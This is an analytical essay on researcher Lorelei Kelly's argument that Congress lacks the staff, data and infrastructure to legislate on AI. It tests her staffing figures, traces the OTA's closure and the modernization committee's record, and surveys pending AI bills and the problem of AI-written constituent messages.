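# Lorelei Kelly on whether Congress is ready to legislate on artificial intelligence

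## Who is Lorelei Kelly, and what does Kelly say is wrong with Congress?

Lorelei Kelly is a researcher and writer who works on how the US Congress gathers, sorts and uses information. She is one of the steadiest advocates of congressional modernization, an effort by members, staff and outside specialists since 2019 to update Congress's technology, data, staffing and procedures. She argues that Congress responds badly to the public mainly because it lacks the means to listen and learn. In *The First Amendment Promise of Deliberative Technology*, Kelly (2026) calls this "less a failure of will than of infrastructure." Since 2023 she has applied the same argument to artificial intelligence, focusing on Congress's capacity to legislate and writing little about what an AI law should contain.

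Kelly worked on security policy before she turned to modernizing Congress. From 1998 to 2006 she ran Security for a New Century, a study group for members of both parties and both chambers, which worked mostly out of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee under Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. She then spent several years with progressive organizations, including the policy foundation of the Congressional Progressive Caucus. In 2012 she founded the Smart Congress project at New America, a Washington think tank, and from 2015 to 2025 she led Georgetown University's work on modernizing Congress. She is now a principal at Public Good Group, a consultancy in Washington and Oakland. According to the biography she filed with the House in March 2026, she also helped the House's modernization committee develop its recommendations, so when she writes about that committee's record, she is writing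 about work she took part in.

### The 2019 report

Kelly (2019) gives her fullest diagnosis in *Modernizing Congress*, which Georgetown's Beeck Center published with support from the Democracy Fund, a philanthropy. She interviewed 18 staff members in three district offices and drew on more than 80 earlier interviews on Capitol Hill. She had expected to find ways to bring standard crowdsourcing methods into lawmaking, as some other democracies have done, but the districts differed too much for one method. She concluded that shared digital infrastructure and common standards for collecting data would do more good. She sorts Congress's problems into knowledge incapacity, physical disconnection and technological obsolescence.

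Knowledge incapacity is the loss of expert staff who served Congress as a whole. Until 1995, members could share subject experts through caucuses and study groups, and Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment. That year, the new House leadership ended the sharing, and Congress defunded the Office. A House member may employ 18 people, divided between Washington and the district, and pays them much less than the private sector pays for similar expertise. When experienced staff leave, the office loses their knowledge of how earlier laws came about. Party leaders supply talking points instead of policy advice, and several staff members told Kelly that these didn't help them explain issues to constituents.

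Kelly calls Congress physically disconnected because members spend short weeks in Washington, have little time together as colleagues, and work apart from much of their staff. The share of House members' personal staff working in district offices rose from 22.5 percent in 1972 to 47.3 percent in 2016. Both figures match Brookings' *Congressional Staff and Operating Expenses* (2019), although the share had already reached 48 percent by 1995 and has changed little since. District staff do casework, helping constituents who have problems with a federal agency, so they often see early where a program is going wrong. The people who draft bills work in Washington, and Kelly found no common system for passing on to them what caseworkers learn.

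Technological obsolescence covers more than old computers. Congressional offices receive millions more messages than they once did, and nearly all are free text that nobody can search or compare across offices. In 2019 Congress had no chief technology officer or chief data officer, its ethics manual dated from 2008, and members were routinely scheduled for two hearings at once. Private firms repackaged public data about lawmaking and sold it to lobbyists at prices many member offices could not afford. Kelly also says that the number of committee hearings fell by half between 1980 and 2016, but that figure needs a better source because her footnote cites a Brookings table of staff numbers, which does not count hearings.

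The three case studies describe offices that found their own ways around these problems. Rick Crawford, a Republican from rural Arkansas, has four district offices and a mobile office, with 12 hours of driving between them. In March 2018 he deleted his Facebook account and gave constituents his cellphone number to text. He also set up councils of local advisers matched to his committee assignments, including one on rivers and maritime affairs. In suburban Massachusetts, the staff of Seth Moulton, a Democrat, obtained a waiver to use the messaging service Slack, held a daily video meeting between Salem and Washington, and built a simple database from a casework survey. When local veterans complained that long official letters buried the one thing they had to do, Moulton introduced the TL;DR Act, a bill to make federal agencies put the required action where readers will see it. This is the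 report's clearest example of casework leading to legislation.

Jim Cooper's office in Nashville fits Kelly's thesis less well. Cooper, a Democrat, replaced open-microphone town halls with smaller moderated conversations in the public library, where his district office was. His staff had been there for years, knew whom to call at the local universities, and saw no urgent need for new technology. But they said that without their long memories, they would want a platform to remind them what Cooper had said and done on an issue. Experienced staff were doing work that Kelly elsewhere wants a system to do, so an office that could keep such staff might need the system less. Three offices willing to admit a researcher are not a representative sample, and Kelly did not measure how often constituents' input changed a bill.

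Kelly's recommendations are mostly practical and local. She says members should bring district staff into policy discussions, record constituent input as structured data (in fixed categories that a computer can sort), begin with the subjects of their own committees, and use their public channels to explain how deliberation and compromise work. She asks universities, libraries, local governments, newsrooms and civic technology groups to act as "information intermediaries" that vet knowledge, convene discussions, give offices technical help and disclose their conflicts of interest. All of this would feed what she calls a knowledge commons, a shared and trustworthy store that any office could use. These recommendations fit awkwardly with her main finding, which is that Congress needs systemwide infrastructure. Nearly all the advice is for single offices and the institutions around them, and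 the most obvious systemwide remedy, a congressional digital service modeled on the British Parliament's, appears only in a footnote.

### Why Kelly prefers curation to crowdsourcing

Kelly's distrust of the online crowd goes back further. In May 2018, the technology site TechCrunch published *Our 'Modern' Congress Doesn't Understand 21st Century Technology* (Shieber, 2018), an essay on Congress's lack of its own digital channel for the public. The essay compared the business of selling social connection to strip-mining democracy. The Social Science Research Council lists it under Shieber's name, but it is very likely Kelly's, because her 2019 report links to it and repeats part of its wording.

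*Congress needs your input (but don’t call it crowdsourcing)*, published on the same site in January 2019, explained why asking the internet for ideas would fail in Congress. Kelly starts from the writer James Surowiecki's conditions for a wise crowd. Its members must be diverse, think independently and hold different local knowledge, and there must be a way to combine their contributions. Kelly argued that on social media, without moderation or verified identity, the crowd too often behaved like "a hired mob." She thought Congress should combine the public's contributions, but it lacked the technology to take them in and a method for separating reliable knowledge from hype and deliberate falsehood. Members therefore used public input largely to gauge opinion, when it could have helped them shape policy.

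Kelly wants curation, by which she means finding material, judging it, and presenting it with context to someone who needs it, as librarians and museum staff do. Timing matters a lot because constituents have the most influence while members are still working out what the problem is. By the time of a formal hearing, members have usually made the main choices.

Curation gives someone the power to decide which constituents are credible. A filter that stops a paid campaign can also stop people who are angry or badly organized but right. Kelly's answer is to rely on bodies that already answer to the public, and she notes that House and Senate gift rules let public universities work with congressional offices more readily than private organizations can. She offers no procedure for constituents whom the curators leave out. Kelly also concedes that Congress lacks both the capacity and the incentive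 to benefit from collective wisdom, and better software would not supply the incentive.

### The staffing figures

Kelly's figures for lost expertise vary between texts. In the January 2019 essay, she writes that Congress has 45 percent less expert capacity than in the 1970s. Elsewhere she writes that committee staffs are 40 percent smaller than in 1980. In an earlier piece about oversight of the National Security Agency, she cited the Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, for the claim that Congress as a whole had about 40 percent less staff than in 1979.

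Two kinds of data can test these claims. The first comes from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan agency in the Library of Congress that researches policy for members and committees. Petersen (2023) counted the names in House telephone directories for *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, and Petersen and Wolanin (2023) did the same for the Senate in *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*. The second comes from Brookings, which counted paid full-time employees in a series that ends in 2015. Reynolds and Ward (2026) did not extend that series when they updated the wider collection, *Vital Statistics on Congress*, in April 2026.

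| Staff | Kind of count | Earlier | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | Directories | 1,991 (1980) | 1,170 (2023) | −41% |
| Senate committees | Directories | 1,307 (1980) | 1,194 (2022) | −9% |
| Committees of both chambers | Payroll | 3,437 (1979) | 2,115 (2015) | −38% |
| Support agencies | Payroll | 6,499 (1979) | 3,833 (2015) | −41% |
| All of Congress, without Capitol Police | Payroll | 25,598 (1979) | 19,625 (2015) | −23% |

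The 40 percent figure for committees is right for the House. For the Senate, the payroll count fell by a third between 1979 and 2015, but the directories show only a slight decline. The claim about Congress as a whole is wrong by a wide margin. Committees and support agencies together did shrink by 40 percent, which may be the source of the number.

Kelly does not define "expert capacity," so the 45 percent figure is hard to check, especially because her 2019 report counts lived experience as expertise. The nearest measure is staffing at Congress's support agencies, which was 44 percent lower in 2013 than in 1979. Most of the lost jobs were at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. The Congressional Research Service lost 28 percent of its staff between 1979 and 2015, while the Congressional Budget Office grew.

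The timing of the committee staff cuts supports Kelly's account better than the round numbers do. House committees had 1,947 staff in 1994 and 1,258 a year later, and the number has fallen only slightly since. As she argues, one Congress made the cut in 1995. The House's total staff grew by about 5 percent between 1977 and 2023, while the staff of leadership offices rose from 62 to 188 and that of the central administrative and technical offices more than quadrupled. Petersen reads part of this as a shift away from collective committee work, which fits Kelly's complaint that power has moved to party leaders.

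### What the House has repaired since 2019

By January 2025 Kelly was writing as much about progress as about decay. In *The Communications Tech Used by Congress Is Absurdly Out of Date*, an essay for The Conversation, she reported that members' district offices got secure Wi-Fi only in 2023. She also reported, from March 2024 congressional testimony, that some meetings stopped at 40 minutes because participants were using the free version of Zoom. Electronic signatures arrived in 2021, two decades after Congress had made them valid in commerce. She wrote that the House spent about $10 million a year on technology innovation and called that 1 percent of what theatergoers had spent on the musical *Hamilton* since 2015, though this compares one year's budget with a decade of ticket sales.

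The $10 million matches the peak of the Modernization Initiatives Account, a House fund that Congress set up in fiscal 2021. Congress cut the account sharply in March 2025, according to Roll Call's *They wanted to ‘fix Congress.’ They still do, modernizers say*. The Committee on House Administration welcomed $4 million for fiscal 2026, for projects such as a staff directory and a casework tracker, in *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Chair Bice Applauds New Modernization Initiative Funding* (2025). A House panel approved the same amount for the following year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rep. Stephanie Bice and the Modernization Subcommittee are rolling out AI* (2026).

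Much of the progress began with the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, which the House created in January 2019 for one year and later extended to four. Derek Kilmer, a Washington Democrat, chaired it, with a Republican vice chair. Kelly writes in *Modernization in Congress* that its members rearranged the hearing room to remove the usual hierarchy and dropped time limits so that witnesses could have a real discussion. The committee passed 202 bipartisan recommendations. When it closed, the Committee on House Administration set up a permanent subcommittee to carry them out, chaired by Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican. "Innovation" was added to the subcommittee's name in 2025. The Senate never formed a counterpart, and Kelly considers it years behind.

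The House has fully implemented about 35 percent of the 202 recommendations, though it has closed many more. The Select Committee closed 43 itself, and the total reached 113 by the end of 2024. The Committee on House Administration listed 67 of those as implemented and 20 as partly implemented. In August 2026, Roll Call's *‘A forever project’* (2026) gave the subcommittee's count as 152 closed and 71 fully implemented. The subcommittee had therefore closed 39 more in about twenty months, while full implementations rose by four, if both tallies use "implemented" in the same way. The subcommittee can close a recommendation without acting on it. For example, the Committee on House Administration's *Recommendations Closed in the 119th Congress* lists paying staff twice a month as "Closed-Not Implemented." The committee's official statement from August 2026, *The Subcommittee on Modernization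 and Innovation Seeks Input* (2026), counts 31 recommendations as still open. Neither that statement nor Roll Call accounts for the remaining 19.

The finished items include digital co-sponsorship of bills and drop-off zones for disabled visitors. Of the 31 open recommendations, 18 need action from House leaders or other committees. J.D. Rackey, a former Select Committee staff member, told Roll Call in 2025 that changes to the congressional calendar and the budget process lacked enough support from leadership. In The Congressional Reform Project's *An Open Letter to The House of Representatives*, from November 2026, organizations from across the political spectrum were still asking for new rules and more resources. These are matters of will, or at least of agreement, and they don't fit easily with Kelly's formula about infrastructure. Her own texts don't fully fit it either. The 2019 report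 blames Congress's "stubborn refusal to fund itself," and after the 2024 election she predicted that Republican leaders would be less inclined to expand its capacity.

Kelly's early texts concern technology in general and say little about AI. The 2019 report mentions machine learning only briefly, noting that members had begun to discuss what automation would do to jobs in their districts but had given very little thought to their own offices. The Committee on House Administration's *Modernization & Innovation* says AI was "barely on the House's radar" during the Select Committee's four years. AI became central to Kelly's writing only in 2023, more than ten years after she began describing Congress's trouble with information.

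## Does weak in-house expertise keep Congress from overseeing AI?

In *Congress' Wicked Problem*, Kelly (2012) drew on dozens of interviews with members and staff and concluded that Congress was "not so much venal and corrupt as it is incapacitated and obsolete."

Kelly distinguishes information from knowledge. Congressional offices have more information than they can read. By knowledge she means information that somebody has checked, put in context and compared with the alternatives, with the whole country in mind. Before the cuts of 1995, the shared staff of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and the members' caucuses did much of this work. One caucus, the Democratic Study Group, had dozens of paying members from both parties, and in 1977 two-thirds of legislative staff relied on its research. After the cuts, Congress still received the information but had lost most of the people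 who sorted it for everyone.

Lobbyists and party leaders took their place. Lobbyists know exactly when to intervene in the making of a bill, and they can hire the staff who understand it. One Senate committee staffer told Kelly that lobbying firms like to see staff burn out because the firms can then hire them at twice the public salary. Party leaders punish members who share knowledge. Kelly thinks members hear too little from people other than lobbyists, but she doesn't want to end lobbying, which the Constitution protects as a form of petition.

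As a result, she argues, members can't judge complex technology for themselves. Her example is the Stop Online Piracy Act, a copyright bill that collapsed in January 2012 after millions of internet users protested. Kelly pointed out that no technologists were present when Congress drafted it. The staff cuts are well documented, but the later steps of her argument rest mostly on interviews, and she doesn't trace any specific bad vote to the lack of a particular expert.

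Recent reporting on AI fits her description. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. AI companies pay for briefings that fill the gap. In one year, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. These totals cover all the companies' lobbying, not just on AI, and don't measure its effect.

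### The OTA and its proposed successors

Congress created the OTA in 1972 because many members felt outmatched by the executive branch on technical questions. Its staff of about 200 produced some 750 reports. Committee leaders requested them, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the requests. A full assessment took 18 to 24 months and went through extensive peer review. OTA staff set out the trade-offs and the gaps in the evidence and left the decision to members. They also testified at hearings and explained technical material in person, which Kelly considers just as important.

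The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was part of Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. Critics said the office duplicated work available elsewhere. Kelly responds that the OTA gave both parties the same trusted material while they were still making policy, which an outside report rarely does. The savings were small. According to Transformer, the office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money.

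Two years is a long time to wait for a report on AI, but a body of this kind can work faster. Germany kept its equivalent, and that helped it publish a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared.

Every couple of years a few lawmakers try to revive the OTA, as Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) recounts. Tudor and Warner (2019), in *The Congressional Futures Office*, instead proposed a new internal body to restore what they called Congress's absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to recognize, take in and use valuable outside knowledge. That year the Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a science and technology team, which has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who has argued for reviving the OTA, told Transformer that this team was "better than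 nothing" but not a full replacement. Zach Graves, who made the case with him in 2018, thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million a year.

The newest proposal is much smaller and has a different purpose. In March 2026, Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, asked House appropriators for $1 million to set up a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, or C-TECH (Wilson 2026, *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Wilson reported that staff at every session felt behind and unsure what the rules allowed. The House already had an AI Center of Excellence, but without dedicated staff or money. C-TECH would begin with six people offering training and office hours on House-approved AI tools. Wilson compares the need to the one that led Congress to create its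 research and budget agencies. But six trainers could not tell a committee whether a company's safety tests were any good, which is the kind of question the OTA existed to answer.

In *Testimony concerning modernization recommendations that build legitimacy for Congress*, submitted for the same hearing, Kelly (2026) called committees the "knowledge centers of Congress" and asked for $10 million for their staff, with some of it reserved for pilot programs. She did not ask for a new OTA. Her request fits her own account of the problem, because committee staff are available while a bill is being developed.

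### Training staff and organizing the Senate

Congress can also teach the staff it already has. Between July and October 2023, Kelly interviewed Capitol Hill staff about the professional certificates they wanted. She described the results in a March 2024 essay for Tech Policy Press. Kelly (2024) wrote in *Digitizing Democracy* that staff in every interview discussed the need to use AI to save time and improve routine work. Staff also cared about cost and credentials, and wanted to learn alongside colleagues.

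Kelly's plan relies on recommendation 102 of the House modernization committee, which led Congress to let member offices pay for certificates in work-related skills. She wants the courses taught by colleges and universities, which have experts in every state, within reach of district staff. She calls Congress "one of the most ‘advised’ organizations on the planet" and argues that neither lobbyists nor parties absorbed in elections will teach staff to think long term. Universities would gain allies in Congress when they badly need them.

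The essay doesn't say how many interviews it draws on, and the staff in it were talking about using AI rather than overseeing it. A staffer who can summarize letters with a chatbot may still not know how to write a testing requirement for the company that built it. Certificate courses could teach both skills, but Kelly doesn't say what they should contain. Turnover is also a problem, because a newly certified staffer is more valuable to a lobbying firm.

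Kelly discusses AI even less in her advice to the Senate. In *Testimony Concerning the Establishment of a Senate Modernization Task Force*, she asked appropriators, for fiscal 2024, to have the Senate create a task force, a subcommittee of its Rules Committee or a caucus to work on modernization. She wanted the new body to first plan how to keep the Senate running in an emergency, since the pandemic and the attack of January 2021 had shown how fragile its communications were. It would also support the Senate's own software projects and look for technology suited to a chamber with six-year terms and a tradition of long debate. Remote hearings, for instance, would let committees hear from small businesses and nonprofits that can't afford the trip to Washington.

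Generative AI appears once in the testimony, as a threat to democracy that reliable public records would help to counter.

### What the *Loper Bright* ruling changed

The wording of statutes has mattered more since June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under that doctrine, judges had for 40 years accepted a federal agency's reading of an unclear law as long as the reading was reasonable. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, and an agency has to persuade them, as New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence After the Chevron Ruling* explains. At oral argument in the case, Justice Elena Kagan said that Congress knows any future AI law will have gaps, according to an opinion article in The Hill.

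Many specialists concluded that Congress must write laws more clearly. FedScoop's *Chevron’s downfall highlights need for clear artificial intelligence laws* applied that conclusion to AI, and Schwartz (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs*, presented a Bipartisan Policy Center report on how Congress could do it. Kelly instead wants better evidence of what Congress meant, which could help a judge even when a law is poorly drafted. In *Could Congress Leverage AI to Help Restore Faith in US Democracy?*, Kelly (2024) suggested that a public AI system built on congressional records and constituents' input would leave "a more inclusive record for clearer statutory interpretation," an idea she repeats in the note to her *First Branch LLM Concept map*.

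This is one of her weaker arguments for the system. Judges who rely on the text of a law give little weight even to committee reports, and they would probably give less to an archive of constituents' views. Under the ruling, Congress can also still avoid much of the technical drafting by expressly giving an agency the power to fill in details. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Future is Loper Bright* suggests the ruling's effects may be less dramatic than either side expects.

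Still, Congress can't delegate carefully without people who know what to delegate. About a year after the ruling, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget in half and the Library of Congress's by 10 percent. The cuts would eliminate more than 1,000 expert positions, according to the article in The Hill.

### The AI Insight Forums

The Senate's biggest effort to learn about AI was a series of nine closed-door AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held them from September to December 2023 with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. The forums took the place of committee hearings, as Wagstaff (2025) noted in a talk on Congress and AI. More than 150 experts took part, according to the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*.

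The guest list for the opening session included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, along with union and civil rights leaders. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected to hearing privately from the heads of the largest technology companies. But people from outside industry also took part in the forums, and the organizers published the guests' written statements. At the session on privacy and liability, Chris Lewis of the advocacy group Public Knowledge called for a comprehensive federal privacy law.

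The four senators published their roadmap in May 2024. It listed subjects where they saw some agreement and left the legislation to committees. Its most concrete proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI research.

Kelly appears to have published nothing about the forums, but they are a useful test of her argument. They have the weakness she describes, because the experts were guests who took their knowledge with them when they left. A permanent staff could have kept comparing the experts' claims and helping committees turn them into bills. Yet the senators heard from more than 150 specialists, including critics of the industry, and no general AI law followed, which suggests that ignorance was not the main obstacle.

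### Would better-informed members act differently?

Kelly's critics offer several other explanations. Cato Unbound's *Congress Shifted to Advocacy. Can It Shift Back?* blames the news cycle. When Google's chief executive testified to the House, some members asked about political bias in search results, and reporters took this as proof that the members didn't understand the company. The essay suggests that the members asked because they cared about how they themselves appeared in those results. It argues that two decades of 24-hour news and social media had turned congressional offices from policy analysis toward publicity, so a new Office of Technology Assessment would make a marginal difference at best.

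Kelly saw the same shift in 2012 but thought the causation ran the other way, with communications staff filling the gap left by policy experts. Both changes sped up in the 1990s, and neither side has evidence showing which caused the other.

Betsy Wright Hawkings, who spent 25 years on Capitol Hill, mostly as a chief of staff, doubts that the OTA did much for ordinary members. In Cato Unbound's *Congressional Tech Knowledge Must Start at Home* (2019), she recalls that most of them didn't know it existed. She also argues that Congress was no more technically literate with the OTA than without it, citing the House's primitive internal computer network. But she admits the OTA was never responsible for that network, so it is weak evidence of the quality of the office's advice. Her recollection of how few members used the office is a bigger problem for Kelly's view, since Kelly praises the old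 system for giving everyone equal access. Kelly herself wrote in a 2012 paper that committees get most of the expertise in Congress.

Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center consulted more than 140 members, staff, lobbyists and academics over 18 months. In *Testimony of Laura Manley*, based on that work, she told a House committee in December 2019 that some offices need a quick answer before a vote, while others want a long study of a new technology. Credible advice is available from many places, but offices without technical staff struggle to decide which expert to believe. Manley therefore wanted scientists and technologists in members' offices and committees, as well as a central body like the OTA. This supports Kelly's claim that Congress can't absorb what it hears, and suggests that rebuilding the institutions of 1995 would solve only part of the problem.

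The hardest question for Kelly comes from Kosar, who told Transformer that Congress could enlarge its support agencies but doesn't seem to want to. Voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few members will argue for more. Kelly's reply is her distinction between infrastructure and will. The Belfer Center report also calls the usual talk of gridlock "a bit hollow" because it misses the root causes. But in 2024 Kelly herself attributed Congress's decline to "deliberate choices," which are a matter of will.

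Kelly could answer that building the infrastructure would change what members want. She does suggest that better local data would give them a reason to serve all their constituents, not only voters and donors. That is possible, but she gives no example of it happening.

Expertise and incentives also affect each other. According to the Brennan Center, hearings in 2018 exposed lawmakers' ignorance of social media, and legislation then stalled, partly because lobbyists gave dubious warnings about side effects. Such warnings work best on people who can't check them, so better staff might have weakened the lobbying, though lawmakers would still have had reasons to listen to it.

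### What Congress has and has not passed

Congress has passed laws on some AI issues. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 coordinates federal AI research. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law setting safety duties for companies that build the most capable models.

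Members had no shortage of drafts. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Several were detailed:

- Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in the fall of 2025. It would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before release. By September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
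- Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of nearly 270 pages in June 2026. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. They later introduced a version as the FRONTIER Act, with rules on transparency, oversight and incident reporting.
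- Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

These bills count against the simplest version of Kelly's argument. Some members know the subject well (Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI), and they have worked with colleagues in the other party to write long and specific proposals. But they haven't agreed on state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. When the question came up again in 2026, more than 250 state lawmakers opposed a federal override. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Caleb Knapp (2026) warned that this dispute could block legislation that otherwise had support. Knapp works for a group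 that lobbies for AI safety laws, but the drafts support his warning, since two of the main proposals include an override.

Technical advisers can't settle whether Washington or the states should govern AI, because the answer depends on members' views of federalism and on which companies and voters they want to please. But part of the dispute is factual. Supporters of a federal override of state laws say that companies will face a patchwork of conflicting rules, and legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026. Knapp replies that the laws states have passed, in California and Illinois for example, build on one another and are becoming a national standard. A nonpartisan staff could compare those laws and estimate what it costs to comply with them. Members now get most such estimates from people with a stake in the answer.

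By the fall of 2026 some senators were asking for more capacity as well as new rules. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026). In a letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader, released in November, Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and needed a select committee with the resources to keep pace with AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

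For years, Kelly has wanted the Senate to build that kind of capacity. The House modernization committee she admires won support from both parties by working on problems they shared. But Hickenlooper also wants his committee to help make Democrats the party Americans trust on AI, which gives Republicans a reason to oppose the committee.

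## How could Congress hear the public when machines can write to it?

Hiring more expert staff would not give Congress a reliable way to hear the public, and Kelly considers that gap just as serious. AI has widened the gap because a program can now write any number of letters that seem to come from different constituents. Kelly took up the problem in *To protect democracy from machines, Congress must modernize our constitutional right*, an essay The Hill published on May 6, 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT.

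Kelly imagined millions of junk petitions written with ChatGPT arriving at a Congress that could barely sort its messages by ZIP code. She also worried that lawmakers who faced tireless "robot lobbyists" would start using AI tools against their own opponents. Her remedy drew on the old practice of petitioning Congress. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government for a redress of grievances, and until the 1940s the House Clerk's office kept a docket of petitions, much as a court does for cases. People who sent a petition expected an answer. Women, Black Americans and Native Americans used petitions to press for suffrage, abolition and treaty rights when they could not vote.

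Others give a similar history. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that works with congressional offices, describes handling petitions as Congress's main activity in its early years. In *Weighing Petitioning in the Balance*, Lee (2022) calls petitioning very important in 19th-century politics and says it has since almost vanished from view. But the docket never guaranteed a hearing. From 1836 to 1844, the House set aside antislavery petitions without discussing them.

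In the mid-20th century Congress passed the work of handling petitions to federal agencies because there was too much of it. Kelly wants the House and the Senate each to build a modern petition system that would sort grievances on a national scale and give members a reason to serve people other than organized interests. She doesn't explain how the system would check who had sent a petition, what would count as an answer, or who would write it. These are large gaps, because a new system would receive far more petitions than the old one did, now that machines can write them.

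### What machine-written messages have done so far

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University had already tested whether lawmakers' offices could spot such letters. As they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, in 2020 their students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues. The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on those letters and had it write new ones. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by the model, to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies, assuming that a busy office would not answer a letter obviously written by a machine.

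The difference in response rates was just 2 percent overall. The rates were virtually identical on gun control and health policy, while the model's letters did slightly worse on policing, taxes and reproductive rights. The experiment measured replies, not votes, and did not include Congress. The model also made mistakes that today's models rarely make, such as writing a letter in which "Rebecca Johnson" was a single father, so the result probably understates how well a machine-written letter would do today.

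Floods of messages used to be easier to catch because many of the messages were identical, but a language model can word each one differently. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on net neutrality in 2017, only 6 percent of the 21.7 million it received were unique.

In the best-documented recent case, Southern California's air quality board received more than 20,000 emails opposing fees it was considering in June 2025 on gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually gets only a handful of comments on an item. A consultant had run the campaign through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform," according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The agency's security team contacted a small number of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the emails.

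The board rejected the fees by 7 votes to 5. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, but the board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, almost 40 local governments were opposed, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. Nobody outside the campaign knows how much of the text AI wrote, and five replies are too few to show how many letters were fake.

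Similar complaints followed elsewhere. San Francisco Bay Area residents told reporters that comments on air rules had been submitted in their names without their knowledge. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) announced that 22 state and local officials wanted an investigation of both California campaigns, though the group is an interested party because it supported the rules. In September 2025, according to Planning Magazine, a run of similar emails made county commissioners in North Carolina suspect an organized campaign for a gas pipeline.

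California responded with a law, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems do not count as members of the public under the state's open-government laws, and nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. People may still use AI to help them participate if they keep to roughly the volume an ordinary person could manage.

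Enforcing this will be hard. *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, warned that officials could find out whether a person had written a comment only by questioning the people who sent it, which would intrude on their privacy and frighten some of them out of commenting. California also lets people comment at local meetings under an alias. Kelly's petition system would run into the same problem.

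These cases involve local and regional bodies. In Congress, the clearest sign of strain so far is in bill drafting. Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026) reported that House lawyers were struggling with error-filled proposals that congressional offices and outside groups had generated with AI. Lobbyists and advocacy groups already use AI agents in their dealings with Congress, according to Keeping Pace, the POPVOX Foundation's newsletter. Congressional staff also use AI to sort constituent mail, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, so AI may sort an AI-written letter before anyone on Capitol Hill reads it.

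### Kelly's turn to organized conversation

At the end of her 2023 essay, Kelly wrote that people's one remaining advantage over machines in politics was that success would always involve showing up in person. Her March 2026 report for the Toda Peace Institute, a nonpartisan peace research organization, builds on that idea and uses Lisa Schirch's distinction between civic and deliberative technology. Civic technology helps people reach the government, for example by signing a petition, reporting a problem or writing to an official. Deliberative technology helps people listen to one another, examine evidence and weigh trade-offs before they tell the government what they think.

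By this definition, the petition system Kelly proposed in 2023 is mostly civic technology. A program that writes letters can overwhelm such a system, but it is much less able to disrupt a discussion among 30 people in a church hall.

Kelly proposes two ways to organize public discussion, the first of which is the Civil Society Field Hearing. Members of Congress have held official hearings outside Washington since the Civil War, when they went to the front lines for testimony. In Kelly's version, a nonprofit, a university or a community group convenes the hearing in a school, church or community center, and local people testify about what a federal or state policy has done to them. The organizers record the testimony, label it so that computers can search it, and send it to legislators, agencies and reporters. If Congress has no way to store the record, a local data cooperative or a trusted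 nonprofit such as the Internet Archive could keep it. The organizers cannot require members of Congress to attend or reply.

Her other model is Fora, a platform that the nonprofit Cortico built with the Center for Constructive Communication at MIT. People talk in small groups, online or in person, and Cortico records them with their consent. AI then looks for themes in the audio and transcripts, and users can explore the results through charts, maps and audio clips of the speakers. The New York City Public Health Corps used Fora during the pandemic and has kept using it.

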